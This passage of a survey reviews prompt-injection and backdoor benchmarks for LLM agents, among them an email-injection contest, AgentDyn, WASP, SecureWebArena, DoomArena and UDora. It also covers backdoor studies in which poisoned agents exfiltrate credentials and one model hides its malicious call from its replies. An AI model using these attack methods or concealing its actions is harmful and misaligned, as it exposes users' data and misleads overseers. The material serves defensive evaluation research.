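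A fully successful attack had to pass five stages. The assistant's search had to retrieve the email, the defense had to miss it, the model had to call the email tool, and the call had to contain the right address and the right content. The contestants never saw the assistant's replies, but they learned which stages each attempt had passed and could revise their emails. They also knew in general terms how the defenses worked.

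There were four detection or prevention methods. A text classifier from Microsoft looked for injections in the email. A second detector, TaskTracker, compared the model's internal activity before and after it read the emails, looking for signs that its task had changed. The third method used another language model to judge the emails, and the fourth, *spotlighting*, marked outside text so the assistant could recognize it as data. A fifth setting combined all four. These five settings, across four levels and two models (Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini), made 40 separate challenges in the first phase.

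Few attempts got all the way through. Of about 371,000 submissions in the first phase, the assistant retrieved 362,000, and they divided almost evenly into those a defense flagged and those it missed:

| First phase | Missed by the defense | Flagged by the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved emails | 180,000 | 183,000 |
| Model called the email tool | 7,200 | 34,000 |
| Address correct | 6,100 | 28,600 |
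| Content correct too | 3,000 | 21,400 |

Only the 3,000 in the left-hand column were real successes, less than 1% of all submissions. Hashmi and colleagues calculate full success rates of 0.814% for the first phase and 0.337% for the second. The organizers also ran the model on flagged emails, which shows what the detectors prevented. About 19% of the flagged emails made the model call the tool, compared with 4% of the emails that got past the defense. Attacks strong enough to make the model call the tool seem to have been easier to detect as well.

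These percentages understate the risk, because the contestants could try hundreds of times, as can anyone who sends email, and one success is enough. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also report the share of teams that eventually solved each challenge they attempted. On the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, 60% of teams beat the text classifier, 44% beat TaskTracker and 32% beat the language-model judge. Even with every defense active at once, 17% succeeded. Across the levels, successful teams needed an average of 89 failed attempts against the classifier and 506 against the judge, though the numbers varied enormously between teams.

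The language-model judge was the strongest single defense. When the organizers later reran the detectors on every first-phase email that had triggered the tool, the judge caught 99.4% of them, while two versions of the text classifier caught 60% and 68%. Abdelnabi and colleagues say the classifiers were weak because ordinary work email is full of instructions, and many of the attacks read like a hurried colleague asking for a favor. The judge's use here doesn't contradict Debenedetti and colleagues' decision to avoid such judges, because a missed attack only lets one email through, and the contest still determined who had won by checking the actual tool call.

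For the second phase, the organizers improved several defenses and blocked close variants of the earlier attacks. No submission beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defenses active. Because the organizers changed many things at once, it is unclear which change helped most. They also used only the two easier ways of supplying emails.

The contest scored attacks but did not measure how often the assistant completed the user's tasks, so its scores don't show whether a model that resisted attacks was also useful. For example, when the assistant had to read many emails, almost no attack succeeded against Phi-3 with spotlighting. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't cope with the complicated formatting, in which case it would probably have been a poor assistant too.

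When replayed on models that the contestants had never targeted, the contest attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 22.8% against GPT-5 with high reasoning. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, they succeeded 32% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the attacks in AgentDojo. The replay counted unauthorized tool calls as successes, while the contest also required getting past a defense, so these rates aren't comparable with the contest's rate of under 1%. Meta SecAlign's results show that a model can resist AgentDojo's standard template and still be vulnerable to handwritten attacks.

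Some of the contest's attacks also worked outside email. 37% of them succeeded against GPT-4o when the assistant was recast as a coding agent that analyzes a data file. GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 new attacks based on the techniques in the successful ones, without any feedback to improve them. Ninety of the new attacks worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 worked on the larger GPT-5.2.

### When the agent has to follow a stranger's instructions

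A defense could score well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction that doesn't come from the user. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that this would make an agent useless, because websites and coworkers constantly give instructions that the agent needs to do its job. They also found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan.

The benchmark has 60 user tasks, 20 in each of three environments called Shopping, GitHub (a site for sharing code) and Daily Life. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in its environment gives 20×9 + 20×9 + 20×10 = 560 attacked cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involve about three applications each. Every task requires the agent to replan and to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party.

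Suppose the user asks the agent to pay someone more than $500. The agent calls the payment tool, which returns a notice that the bank has emailed a one-time password to approve the transaction. The agent has to open the inbox, find an email that didn't exist when it started, and use the code. Because the user's request didn't mention email, a tool filter would probably have removed access to the inbox at the start. A detector might also block the bank's notice because it contains an instruction.

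Li and colleagues also changed where the attacks appear. In one AgentDojo task, the agent looks up a woman's email address on her personal website, and the page's main text contains the attack. They object that she has no reason to attack her own visitors, and that it's unreasonable to expect a defense to know that she didn't write those words. On AgentDyn's web pages, the attack appears in an advertising banner, which outsiders can buy.

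On AgentDojo, most of the defenses they compared kept GPT-4o's utility under attack above 50%. The results on AgentDyn were very different:

| Defense, with GPT-4o unless stated | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI detector | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
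| PromptGuard2 detector | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign (its own model) | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program and controls where data may flow, so planted text can't add steps. On AgentDojo, this brought the attack success rate close to zero while the agent still completed many tasks. On AgentDyn, it stopped every attack but completed no tasks, because a program written in advance has no step for a password request that arrives halfway through.

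Progent and DRIFT allow some changes during the run. Progent updates the agent's permissions as the agent works, but with more than 30 tools it often set the permissions incorrectly, and the mistakes accumulated until the agent had almost no utility. DRIFT makes a plan and then checks whether departures from it are acceptable. It preserved the most utility of the defenses that restrict an agent's actions, but only about half of GPT-4o's utility without a defense.

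The detectors failed in different ways. ProtectAI's detector, which Debenedetti and colleagues had tested in 2024, treated helpful instructions as attacks and blocked nearly everything. PromptGuard2 rarely interfered with clean runs, but when it found an attack, it discarded the whole tool output, including the information the user needed. It also missed enough attacks to leave the attack success rate at 27%.

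Meta SecAlign offered the best balance of security and utility. Its ASR was 9.0%, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo, and its utility under attack was 53%, compared with about 80% on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues consider this kind of security training the most practical approach. But some of Meta SecAlign's advantage may have another cause. Without an attack, it completed 55% of the tasks, while the Llama model it is based on completed only 10%, and security training alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

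*AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a later defense that did better than most of those in the table. It reports an ASR of 0.0% with 48.3% utility on AgentDyn, which it compares with the published results for the other defenses. The defense was tested only against the standard attack template, and its developers found some loss of utility hard to avoid because helpful instructions can look so much like malicious ones.

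All of AgentDyn's tasks depend on instructions from third parties, which makes it as extreme in one direction as AgentDojo is in the other. CaMeL might suit a company whose agent only pays bills in a standard format. AgentDyn also has only 60 user tasks, so each one counts for 1.7 percentage points of benign utility, and small gaps in the table mean little. Because agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, Li and colleagues instructed them to finish without asking, though a real user might have welcomed the question, particularly before a large payment.

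The attacks are also weak against newer models. Without any added defense, they succeeded 0.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.0% against GPT-5.1, which Li and colleagues think may partly reflect training on well-known attack templates. When they designed attacks for the specific scenarios, the rates rose only to 3.0% and 5.6%. A bad defense still reduces task completion as much as ever, though. With no attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks, but only 13.3% once Li and colleagues added a detector called PIGuard.

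## How are shopping, web and desktop environments turned into security tests?

Shopping, web and desktop environments built for capability research contain no attackers, so security researchers have to add them, whereas AgentDojo and AgentDyn included attackers from the start.

### Adding an attacker to an honest environment

Tests should place hostile text where an outsider could write it. On a shopping site, sellers write the titles of their own products and customers write reviews, but neither can change the checkout page. Anyone who controls the checkout page has no reason to trick an agent, since every customer already types a card number into it. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) criticizes earlier tests of web agents for giving the attacker too much power, among other faults.

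The attacker's goal has to be something the environment allows. WebShop's agent can only search, browse and buy, so an attacker can do little more than cause a wrong purchase. On a site for sharing code, the attacker might want the agent to delete a project or make a stranger its owner. Getting an agent to print a silly phrase is easier to check, but it doesn't show that the agent would complete a damaging task.

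*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents REEF, a benchmark with nine simulated websites, 326 attacker's goals and 8,316 test cases. Each case has three checkers written as code. They check whether the agent completed the user's task, whether the attacker's goal was met, and whether there are signs that the agent undid the damage before it finished. The attacker's goal must also be unmet when the run begins. Otherwise, an account setting that already matched the attacker's goal would count as a successful attack.

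REEF counts an attack only if its effect is still there at the end. This makes sense for a changed setting but is more doubtful for a public post, which people may read before the agent deletes it.

An automated attacker that learns from earlier runs succeeded 20.36% of the time across eight agents. The agents' success rate on users' own tasks fell from 61.9% to 44.4%.

AgentDojo ensures that the agent encounters the attack, but an agent browsing a website may never open the page with the hostile comment. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026), which compares single-agent and multi-agent web systems, therefore interprets the ASR alongside an exposure rate and treats a low ASR as evidence of robustness only when exposure is high. For one attack that steals session data, it reports both a strict ASR, which requires the complete data to reach the attacker, and an inclusive ASR, which also counts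 partial leaks.

### A dishonest seller in WebShop

*UDora* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2025) turned WebShop into a security test by replacing one search result. It used shopping instructions for which an agent could find a suitable product on the first page of results, then replaced one of the unsuitable products with an item the attacker chose and added text to that item's title.

The planted item always fails the customer's request, in one of four ways:

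- *Price mismatch*: the item fits except that it costs 1,000 to 10,000 times too much.
- *Attribute mismatch*: the item has the wrong features or brand, such as Adidas shoes for a customer who asked for Nike.
- *Category mismatch*: the price is right, but the item is a different kind of product, such as electronics in place of food.
- *All mismatch*: both the category and the price are wrong.

Each objective has 15 cases, three instructions from each of five product categories, for 60 cases in total. Zhang and colleagues tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B. *Pair-Aware Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed the same protocol with a new attack, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

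| Objective | UDora, Llama | UDora, Ministral | 2026 attack, Llama | 2026 attack, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price mismatch | 67% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Attribute mismatch | 87% | 93% | 60% | 53% |
| Category mismatch | 80% | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| All mismatch | 13% | 73% | 7% | 7% |
| Average ASR | 61.75% | 91.5% | 26.67% | 28.33% |

The two models tested in UDora never chose the planted item when its title contained no attack. A plain handwritten instruction in the title worked 8.5% of the time on Llama and 28.25% on Ministral. The higher rates came from software that used access to the model's internals to search for effective text. A real seller would not have that access to a closed commercial assistant, so these results mainly concern small open models.

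UDora's averages also favor the attacker because they include every case where any of several versions of the attack worked, while a seller can publish only one title at a time. The better of the two main versions had a success rate of 56.75% on Llama and 81.75% on Ministral.

The 2026 attack has weaker results in the table, but Xu and colleagues used a harder test. UDora's search relies on the model's single most probable response. Xu and colleagues let the model choose at random among likely words, so the same page could lead to different purchases between runs. When they reran UDora's two main versions this way, each succeeded in 8.33% of cases on Llama and 6.67% on Qwen. The random choices probably explain much of the fall from 56.75%, but the rerun also used one fixed configuration of each version and a different starting point for the search. With 15 cases per objective, one case changes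 an objective's success rate by almost seven percentage points.

### What WebShop's reward can see

WebShop's reward would be lower for most of these bad purchases, but the reduction would not reflect how bad they are. An uncompromised agent earned 0.75 for buying the $95 sneakers, which were just over the customer's limit, and a hijacked agent would earn the same for buying an otherwise perfect pair at $95,000. A missing attribute would also reduce the reward by a quarter, while the wrong kind of product could reduce it to zero.

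Averages make the attack harder to see. If an otherwise perfect agent falls for the price attack in one run out of five, its success rate drops to 80%, but its task score drops only from 100 to 95. An agent that was never attacked could get either result by making ordinary mistakes.

An attack that steers the agent from one *suitable* product to another does not lower its reward. This may be the most realistic attack, since an ordinary seller would rather outsell a rival's equally good shirt than sell groceries to someone looking for electronics, but none of the four objectives tests it. A checker that records which product the agent picked could detect the attack, but only if researchers compared the results with how often the agent picks that product without an attack. For example, an agent choosing at random among four suitable shirts would pick the attacker's shirt a quarter of the time.

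UDora's checker records a success when the agent clicks the planted item in the search results, but in WebShop that click only opens the product page. The agent could still notice the absurd price, go back and buy something else. The ASR therefore doesn't measure how often the agent would have bought the planted item.

### Starting an attack and finishing it

WASP measures how often an agent starts to follow the attacker's instructions and how often it completes the attacker's task. It uses working copies of Reddit and GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write posts, comments or reports of software problems, but can't change the page layout or edit what other people have written.

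The attacker has 12 possible goals on GitLab and nine on Reddit, including deleting the user's project, adding the attacker as its owner and changing the email address on the user's account. Each site also has two benign tasks, which are deliberately easy, such as upvoting a post. Combining each site's tasks with its attacker goals and two ways of presenting the attack gives 48 cases on GitLab and 36 on Reddit, for a total of 84.

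For the first measure, a language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and decides whether the attack diverted it from the user's task. For the second, code inspects the final state of the site for the attacker's goal. Separate code checks the user's task. These were some of the results in 2025, without any added warning about attacks:

| Model | Started following the attacker | Finished the attacker's goal | Completed the user's task |
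|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, reading page text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o, with screenshots added | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6% | 3.6% | 60.7% |
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |

o1 started to follow the attacker in 72 of its 84 runs and completed 14 of the attacks, or about one for every five it started. GPT-4o with page text completed one out of 27. An agent might look dependable if judged only by the last column, or secure if judged only by the middle column, even if it often starts to follow the attacker.

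Most of the attacker's goals take several steps, such as reaching the right settings page, filling in a form and saving it. In one set of GPT-4o runs, the agent took a first step toward the attacker's goal nearly half the time. It sometimes then returned to the user's task, but it often got confused and clicked on things that helped neither the user nor the attacker. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". A more capable agent that was just as likely to follow an attacker's instructions would do more damage, and o1's higher finishing rate is consistent with this.

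The agents' ordinary scores are also consistent with this. On unattacked tasks from the same two sites, GPT-4o with page text succeeded 19% of the time and o1 21%. But those tasks were much harder than upvoting a post, so they don't show how often the agents would have completed WASP's own user tasks without an attack. The table therefore can't show how much of the lost utility the attacks caused.

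The starting rate is also more useful for comparing defenses. A warning in the agent's standing instructions cut GPT-4o's starting rate from 42.9% to 22.6% in the version with screenshots. Its finishing rate fell from 3.6% to 1.2%, but that was a drop from only three runs to one.

The attack success rate for o1 on the same runs could be 86% or 17%, depending on the measure. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts any diversion from the user's task as a successful attack, even if the attacker gains nothing. The paper uses this stricter standard out of caution, and it gives an undefended agent a higher attack success rate than WASP's measure of completed attacks would.

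More recent models seem much less willing to start following an attacker's instructions. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, wrote new versions of attacks from WASP and several other papers, based on their published descriptions, and tested them on a separate set of simulated websites. Across these and other handwritten attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 followed the attacker in none of 140 runs with multi-step tasks. The true rate could still be as high as 2.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

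The model's inability to do the tasks doesn't explain that result. Of the 40 runs based on published attacks, Saban separately checked the 28 in which the model could do the user's task, and still found no successful attack. This check matters because an attack meant to stop a model from working can appear to succeed on a task the model would have failed anyway. This had happened with GPT-4o, which couldn't complete any of the multi-step tasks.

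Saban also planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would have allowed a direct comparison with WASP, but Anthropic had already withdrawn the model. In addition, the new attacks only approximated the old ones. Their failure shows that a familiar style of attack no longer works on those two models, but it is weaker evidence that the models would resist text that an automated search has tuned to a particular model.

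### Scoring thoughts, actions and results separately

*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) divides an attack into more stages. It tests nine agents on 330 attacked tasks in six web environments and gives each of the 2,970 runs three yes-or-no scores.

For the first score, GPT-4o reads the agent's reasoning at the start of the task and judges whether the agent intends to comply with the attack. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 85.5% of a sample of 200 reasoning records. For the second score, human experts read the full run and look for dangerous actions. Two experts independently scored a tenth of the runs, and their Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect) was 0.88. The third score uses the environment's logs to determine whether the attacker's goal was met.

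These scores show where an agent stopped. When the attack was a *jailbreak*, a request worded to get around a model's safety training, GPT-5 intended to comply in 80% of cases but delivered what the attacker wanted in only 40%. Aguvis, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, intended to follow text injected into a page in 53.33% of cases but never completed the attack. Ying and colleagues found that agents often planned to comply but stopped before a dangerous step, or began the plan and abandoned it partway.

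The gap between starting and finishing could reflect caution in some cases and incompetence in others. An agent that recognizes the danger at the last moment has a working safeguard, even if a late one, but it gets the same outcome score as an agent that has no safeguard and can't find the "Save" button. Someone still has to read the run to tell them apart.

Pop-ups produced almost no such gap. They achieved the attacker's goal in 76.67% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, and GPT-5's score was 96.67% at every stage. Attacks in ordinary page text did so in 0% to 46.67% of cases. Each percentage comes from about 30 runs per model, so small differences between models mean little. The paper's discussion describes Gemini 2.5 Pro as comparatively resilient, but in its results Gemini's average of 65% is the highest of the five general-purpose models.

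The high pop-up rates partly reflect a powerful attacker. In SecureWebArena, the attacker can control a site's structure, styling and content, whereas WASP's attacker can only post like any other user. A pop-up attack may also succeed with a single click, while many of WASP's goals need several correct steps.

### Adding attacks to a benchmark without rewriting it

Each of these tests required new tasks or new checkers for a single environment. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents software that can add attacks to many existing benchmarks. Its *attack gateway* wraps around the original environment and can insert hostile text into the response to a tool call before the agent reads it. The agent, the user tasks and the original checker stay the same.

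The researcher specifies which part of the environment is hostile, which attack to use, and a *success filter*, the second checker. If the hostile part is a user trying to get money from an airline's assistant, the filter could check for an unauthorized refund. If it is a product catalog, the filter could check for the customer's name and ZIP code in a request to the catalog. The same attack can then run in a different environment with a new gateway.

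Boisvert and colleagues applied this to τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. In 115 retail tasks, the product catalog tried to extract customers' personal data:

| Model | User task completed, no attack | User task completed, under attack | ASR | Both task and attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.3% | 39.1% | 34.8% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2% | 48.4% | 39.1% | 18.0% |

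They call the last column the *stealth rate*, because a customer whose order went through has little reason to suspect a theft. Subtracting it from the completion rate gives the share of runs that completed the task without leaking data. GPT-4o completed 39.1% of the tasks under attack, but in 14.8% of all runs it completed the task and also leaked data, which leaves 24.3%. Claude did better by this standard, at 30.4%, even though it leaked data more often overall.

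Claude did much better when the user was the attacker. In 50 airline tasks, malicious users succeeded against Claude 2.7% of the time, compared with 29.3% for GPT-4o. Boisvert and colleagues contrast the 2.7% with Claude's 39.1% attack success rate in the retail test to show how much the choice of attacker matters. But the tests also used different tasks and agent software, which may explain part of the difference.

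The framework can also test defenses. One defense uses GPT-4o as a guard that ends the task as soon as it detects an attack, which counts as a failure for the user. In the retail test, the guard reduced the attack success rate against Claude from 39.1% to 11.3%, but also cut task completion under attack from 48.4% to 27.2%. Without an attack, the guard barely affected task completion, and Claude still completed 66.1% of the tasks.

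On a copy of Reddit with a hostile advertising banner, the same guard cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o from 80.7% to zero. With the guard, the agent also completed none of the user's tasks, compared with 11.4% without it, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working would still achieve that goal.

A second guard, Llama Guard, caught none of the τ-bench attacks. Boisvert and colleagues had set it to flag only the misuse of code tools, so this result is weak evidence of how it would perform with a broader setting.

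### Harm at a desktop, with or without an attacker

DoomArena also sketches a gateway for OSWorld that plants attacks in the user's files. But a desktop agent can do serious damage without any such attack. OS-Harm, a 2025 benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, has tasks in which the user asks for something harmful, tasks in which an outsider has planted instructions, and tasks in which any harm comes from the model's own mistakes.

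*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests a new defense against the planted instructions and the model's own misbehavior. The tests cover a web browser, an email program, a code editor, office software, the operating system and tasks involving several applications. One example shows why the model's own misbehavior is difficult to check. An agent setting up a programming project changes the computer's main version of Python to get the code to run. The project works, but other software that depends on the old version breaks, and the repair may require reinstalling the system.

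When an attacker plants an instruction, a checker can look for the specific outcome the attacker wanted. A model's own mistake could be almost anything, so checking one particular file or setting isn't enough to detect it. OS-Harm uses an automated judge, which can consider the whole run but can also misjudge it.

The defense uses another language model to predict each action's immediate and later effects, and has the agent reconsider if it predicts a problem. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on OS-Harm and WASP. They also trained a smaller version on 1,500 examples from OS-Harm, so a good score by that version on OS-Harm would be weak evidence that it can recognize danger in unfamiliar tasks.

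### How the tests differ

| Test | Who controls the hostile text | What counts as attack success | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, in UDora's version | A seller, through one product title | The agent selects the planted product | A check of which product the agent selected |
| WASP | An ordinary user of the site | Either diversion from the user's task or completion of the attacker's goal | A language model for diversion, code for completion |
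| OS-Harm | The user, an outsider or nobody | Harmful behavior during the task | An automated judge |
| SecureWebArena | The user or someone who controls the page | Intent to comply, a dangerous action or completion of the attacker's goal | GPT-4o for intent, people for actions, logs for completion |
| DoomArena | Whoever controls the part marked as hostile | Whatever the success filter specifies | A success filter for each environment |
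| REEF | The user or someone who can place content on the page | The attacker's goal is met and still in place at the end | Code |

These tests differ so much that a model's attack success rate on one doesn't carry over to another. GPT-4o completed the attacker's goal in 1.2% to 3.6% of WASP's cases without an added warning. In SecureWebArena, attacks in page text succeeded against it 30% of the time and pop-ups 86.67%. In DoomArena's copy of Reddit, pop-ups succeeded 97.4% of the time. WASP also uses a copy of Reddit, so the type of website can't explain most of that range. The attacker's access to the page and the number of steps needed for success probably explain more.

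## Why do ordinary task scores miss a backdoor?

An attacker who publishes a model with a backdoor wants people to use it, so the model has to do well on ordinary tests. A benchmark that never presents the backdoor's trigger measures only the model's normal behavior.

Indirect prompt injection is easier to test for than an unknown backdoor. A researcher can write a hostile instruction and put it in the inbox, but doesn't know what input would trigger the backdoor.

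### Four rates and a comparison model

Researchers who study backdoors know the trigger because they planted it. They can run the same tasks with and without it, and check each run for both the user's task and the attacker's goal. This gives four rates:

| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| User's task completed | Clean success | Success with the trigger |
| Attacker's goal met | False activation | Triggered ASR |

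A well-hidden backdoor has a high attack success rate when the trigger is present, almost never activates without it, and leaves the agent's success rate on clean tasks normal. If the agent also usually completes the user's task when the trigger is present, the user may not notice anything wrong even during an attack.

Researchers also need a comparison model trained the same way but without the poisoned examples, to show what a normal score is. Training on a task usually improves performance, so comparing the poisoned model with the model before training could hide damage from the poison.

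Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, include such a model. They trained small open models to do software tasks with shell commands. Once the system date reaches a chosen year, the backdoored version makes the tool call the user needs and adds another that sends out the user's credentials. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 conversations in each condition:

| Version of the model | Correct call, no trigger | Malicious call, trigger present | Malicious call, no trigger |
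|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on clean data | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on clean and poisoned data | 89.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% |

On ordinary requests, the backdoored model did slightly better than the clean one. About 97% of its triggered malicious calls came alongside the correct call, so the user's work usually still got done. None of its replies mentioned the malicious call, but the original model, given the same call and its result, mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. The training had taught the backdoored model to omit the call from its replies, which is another reason not to rely on an agent's account of its own work.

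### The 2024 studies

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, planted backdoors in three open models: ChatGLM3-6B, AgentLM-7B and AgentLM-13B. In an operating-system task, a trigger in the user's instruction made the agent download and run a malicious program. In web navigation and WebShop, the trigger was on a page, and the agent clicked a hidden button or bought the attacker's product. The ranges below cover all three models and two training methods:

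| Task | Triggered ASR | False activation | Correct steps without the trigger, backdoored models | Correct steps without the trigger, original models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 85–100% | 0% | 61.2–71.5% | 66.8–70.9% |
| Web navigation | 91.4–100% | 0% | 69.2–92.3% | 69.2% |
| WebShop | 94.4–100% | 0% | 86.4–99.1% | 92.4–100% |

The last two columns show how often the agent took the right steps, not how often it completed the task. An agent can get nine steps out of ten right and still fail. The results therefore show that the backdoored agents behaved much like the originals from step to step, but not whether they finished as many tasks.

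The attacker in these experiments also had a lot of influence over training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the main experiments poisoned half of the task training data, so they don't show that a small amount of poisoned data is enough to implant a backdoor.

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, distinguished three kinds of backdoor:

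- *Query attack*: the trigger is in the user's request.
- *Observation attack*: the trigger is in something a tool returns, such as a page of search results.
- *Thought attack*: the agent takes intermediate steps that the attacker chose, but the final result stays correct.

They tested query and observation attacks on WebShop with LLaMA2-7B-Chat. The query attack made the agent search only for Adidas products when a user asked for sneakers. With the observation attack, the agent searched normally but bought Adidas sneakers whenever they appeared in the results, even if another product was better. The rewards are averages on WebShop's 100-point scale:

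| Model | Reward, other requests | Reward, sneaker requests | Sneaker requests completed | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, on the query test | 58.64 | 65.36 | 86% | 0% |
| Query attack | 60.75 | 48.33 | 94% | 100% |
| Clean, on the observation test | 58.64 | 64.47 | 86% | 9% |
| Observation attack | 65.06 | 39.98 | 89% | 78% |

Both backdoored models scored higher than the clean model on requests without the trigger. Extra training probably explains much of this, because clean models trained on 50 more unpoisoned examples also improved, to 61.74 and 62.31. The clean model had a 9% attack success rate on the observation test because a model without a backdoor sometimes buys Adidas too.

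On sneaker requests, the backdoored agents completed more purchases but earned much lower rewards, partly because a single brand often had no good match for the request. Anyone who looked only at the completion rate would have missed the problem. It could also be hard to see in the average reward if sneaker requests were rare. For example, if they made up 2% of a benchmark, the query attack's 17-point drop would lower the overall average by only about 0.3 points.

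Yang and colleagues tested the thought attack on ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks. The agent learned to use one particular service whenever a user wanted a translation, and it still completed about as many tasks as a clean agent. An attacker who ran that service could read everything users sent to it. The translations are correct, so even when the trigger is present, a checker has to look at the list of tool calls, not just the result, to find evidence of the backdoor.

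### Backdoored agents that look like upgrades

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, studied poisoned training data on τ-bench and on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. The backdoor made the agent send private information to the attacker's server. On 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, two sizes of Qwen2.5 gave these results:

| Version of the model | Task success, 3B | ASR, 3B | Task success, 7B | ASR, 7B |
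|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.0% | – | 22.6% | – |
| Clean training | 36.8% | – | 41.7% | – |
| 5% poisoned | 33.0% | 47.0% | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 25% poisoned | 34.5% | 99.7% | 36.5% | 100% |
| 50% poisoned | 29.6% | 100% | 39.1% | 100% |

Boisvert and colleagues write that the compromised models consistently match clean ones, but all six poisoned models scored 2 to 7 points lower. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance could explain most of the individual gaps. Still, all six gaps go in the same direction, which suggests a real difference.

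A company that downloaded one of these models would have no clean version to compare it with. It could only compare the 7B model with the original, and it would see task success rise from 22.6% to at least 35.4%. On WebArena, task success similarly rose from 0.6% for the original Qwen model to 17.0% for a poisoned one, which had an attack success rate of 100%.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without access to its training data. Developers often train a small model on recordings of a larger one at work. Boisvert and colleagues used prompt injection on the larger model by planting instructions in the websites and tools it used, so some of the recordings showed it obeying the attacker. On τ-bench, the small model trained on these recordings completed 43.8% of its tasks, slightly more than the clean model. The planted text worked on the small model in 17% of cases before this training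 and in 100% afterward.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing tasks. It raised ordinary task success but didn't remove the backdoor. An agent that completes the task and leaks the data gets the same reward as one that completes it without leaking, so this kind of training doesn't discourage the leak.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Trigger*, built a WebShop backdoor that activates fully only when several triggers appear in the right order. Across four text models, its average ASR was between 97% and 100%, with almost no false activation. They also tested how well the models coped when WebShop returned an empty first response or random wrong pages. Each cell gives the success rate of the model with clean training, followed by that of the backdoored model:

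| Model | Normal WebShop | Empty first response | Random wrong pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7B | 56% → 68% | 59% → 61% | 39% → 47% |
| AgentEvol-7B | 78% → 80% | 55% → 78% | 55% → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% → 3% | 0% → 0% | 4% → 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% → 10% | 22% → 10% | 8% → 7% |

The backdoor improved the two models that already had WebShop training and made the other two worse or no better. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to poisoned examples in which part of the trigger sequence was missing and the agent returned to its normal task, which taught it to recover from unexpected pages. A clean model trained on similar recovery examples might gain just as much, but the comparison didn't include one. The results do show that a backdoored agent can outscore a clean one on a robustness test, at least when the test covers only accidental faults.

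### Triggers in plans, memory and tools

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) use "backdoor" more broadly in *BackdoorAgent*. Many of their attacks leave the model unchanged and put the trigger in the agent's plan, the documents it retrieves from memory or the output of its tools. This allowed them to test hosted models, whose training an outsider can't alter. Their four applications are question answering, coding, web use and driving decisions.

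Feng and colleagues report that, with GPT models, triggers persisted most often in attacks through memory (77.97%), followed by tools (60.28%) and planning (43.58%). Their detailed results show that these figures are attack success rates averaged over attacks and tasks, so they don't directly measure how long a trigger survived. The memory figure applies when the attacker poisons 20% of the memory. At 10%, it falls to 53.06%, below the figure for tools.

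In the coding tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to perform a destructive operation, such as deleting a database, which it can do while still writing correct code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75.8% of these tasks without an attack and 85.4% under one memory attack, even though the attack succeeded 86.5% of the time. Under the same attack, GPT-4o-mini's score fell only slightly, from 59.0% to 56.7%, while the attack succeeded 98.0% of the time.

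The question-answering results are harder to interpret because the attacker wanted a wrong answer. Under another memory attack, Gemini 3 Flash had 87.1% accuracy and an 81.6% ASR. At least 68% of the runs must therefore have counted as both a correct answer and a successful attack, which suggests that at least one of the checkers is too lenient. Accuracy also did not always stay high, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 77.6% to 44.5% under one attack.

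### Testing without knowing the trigger

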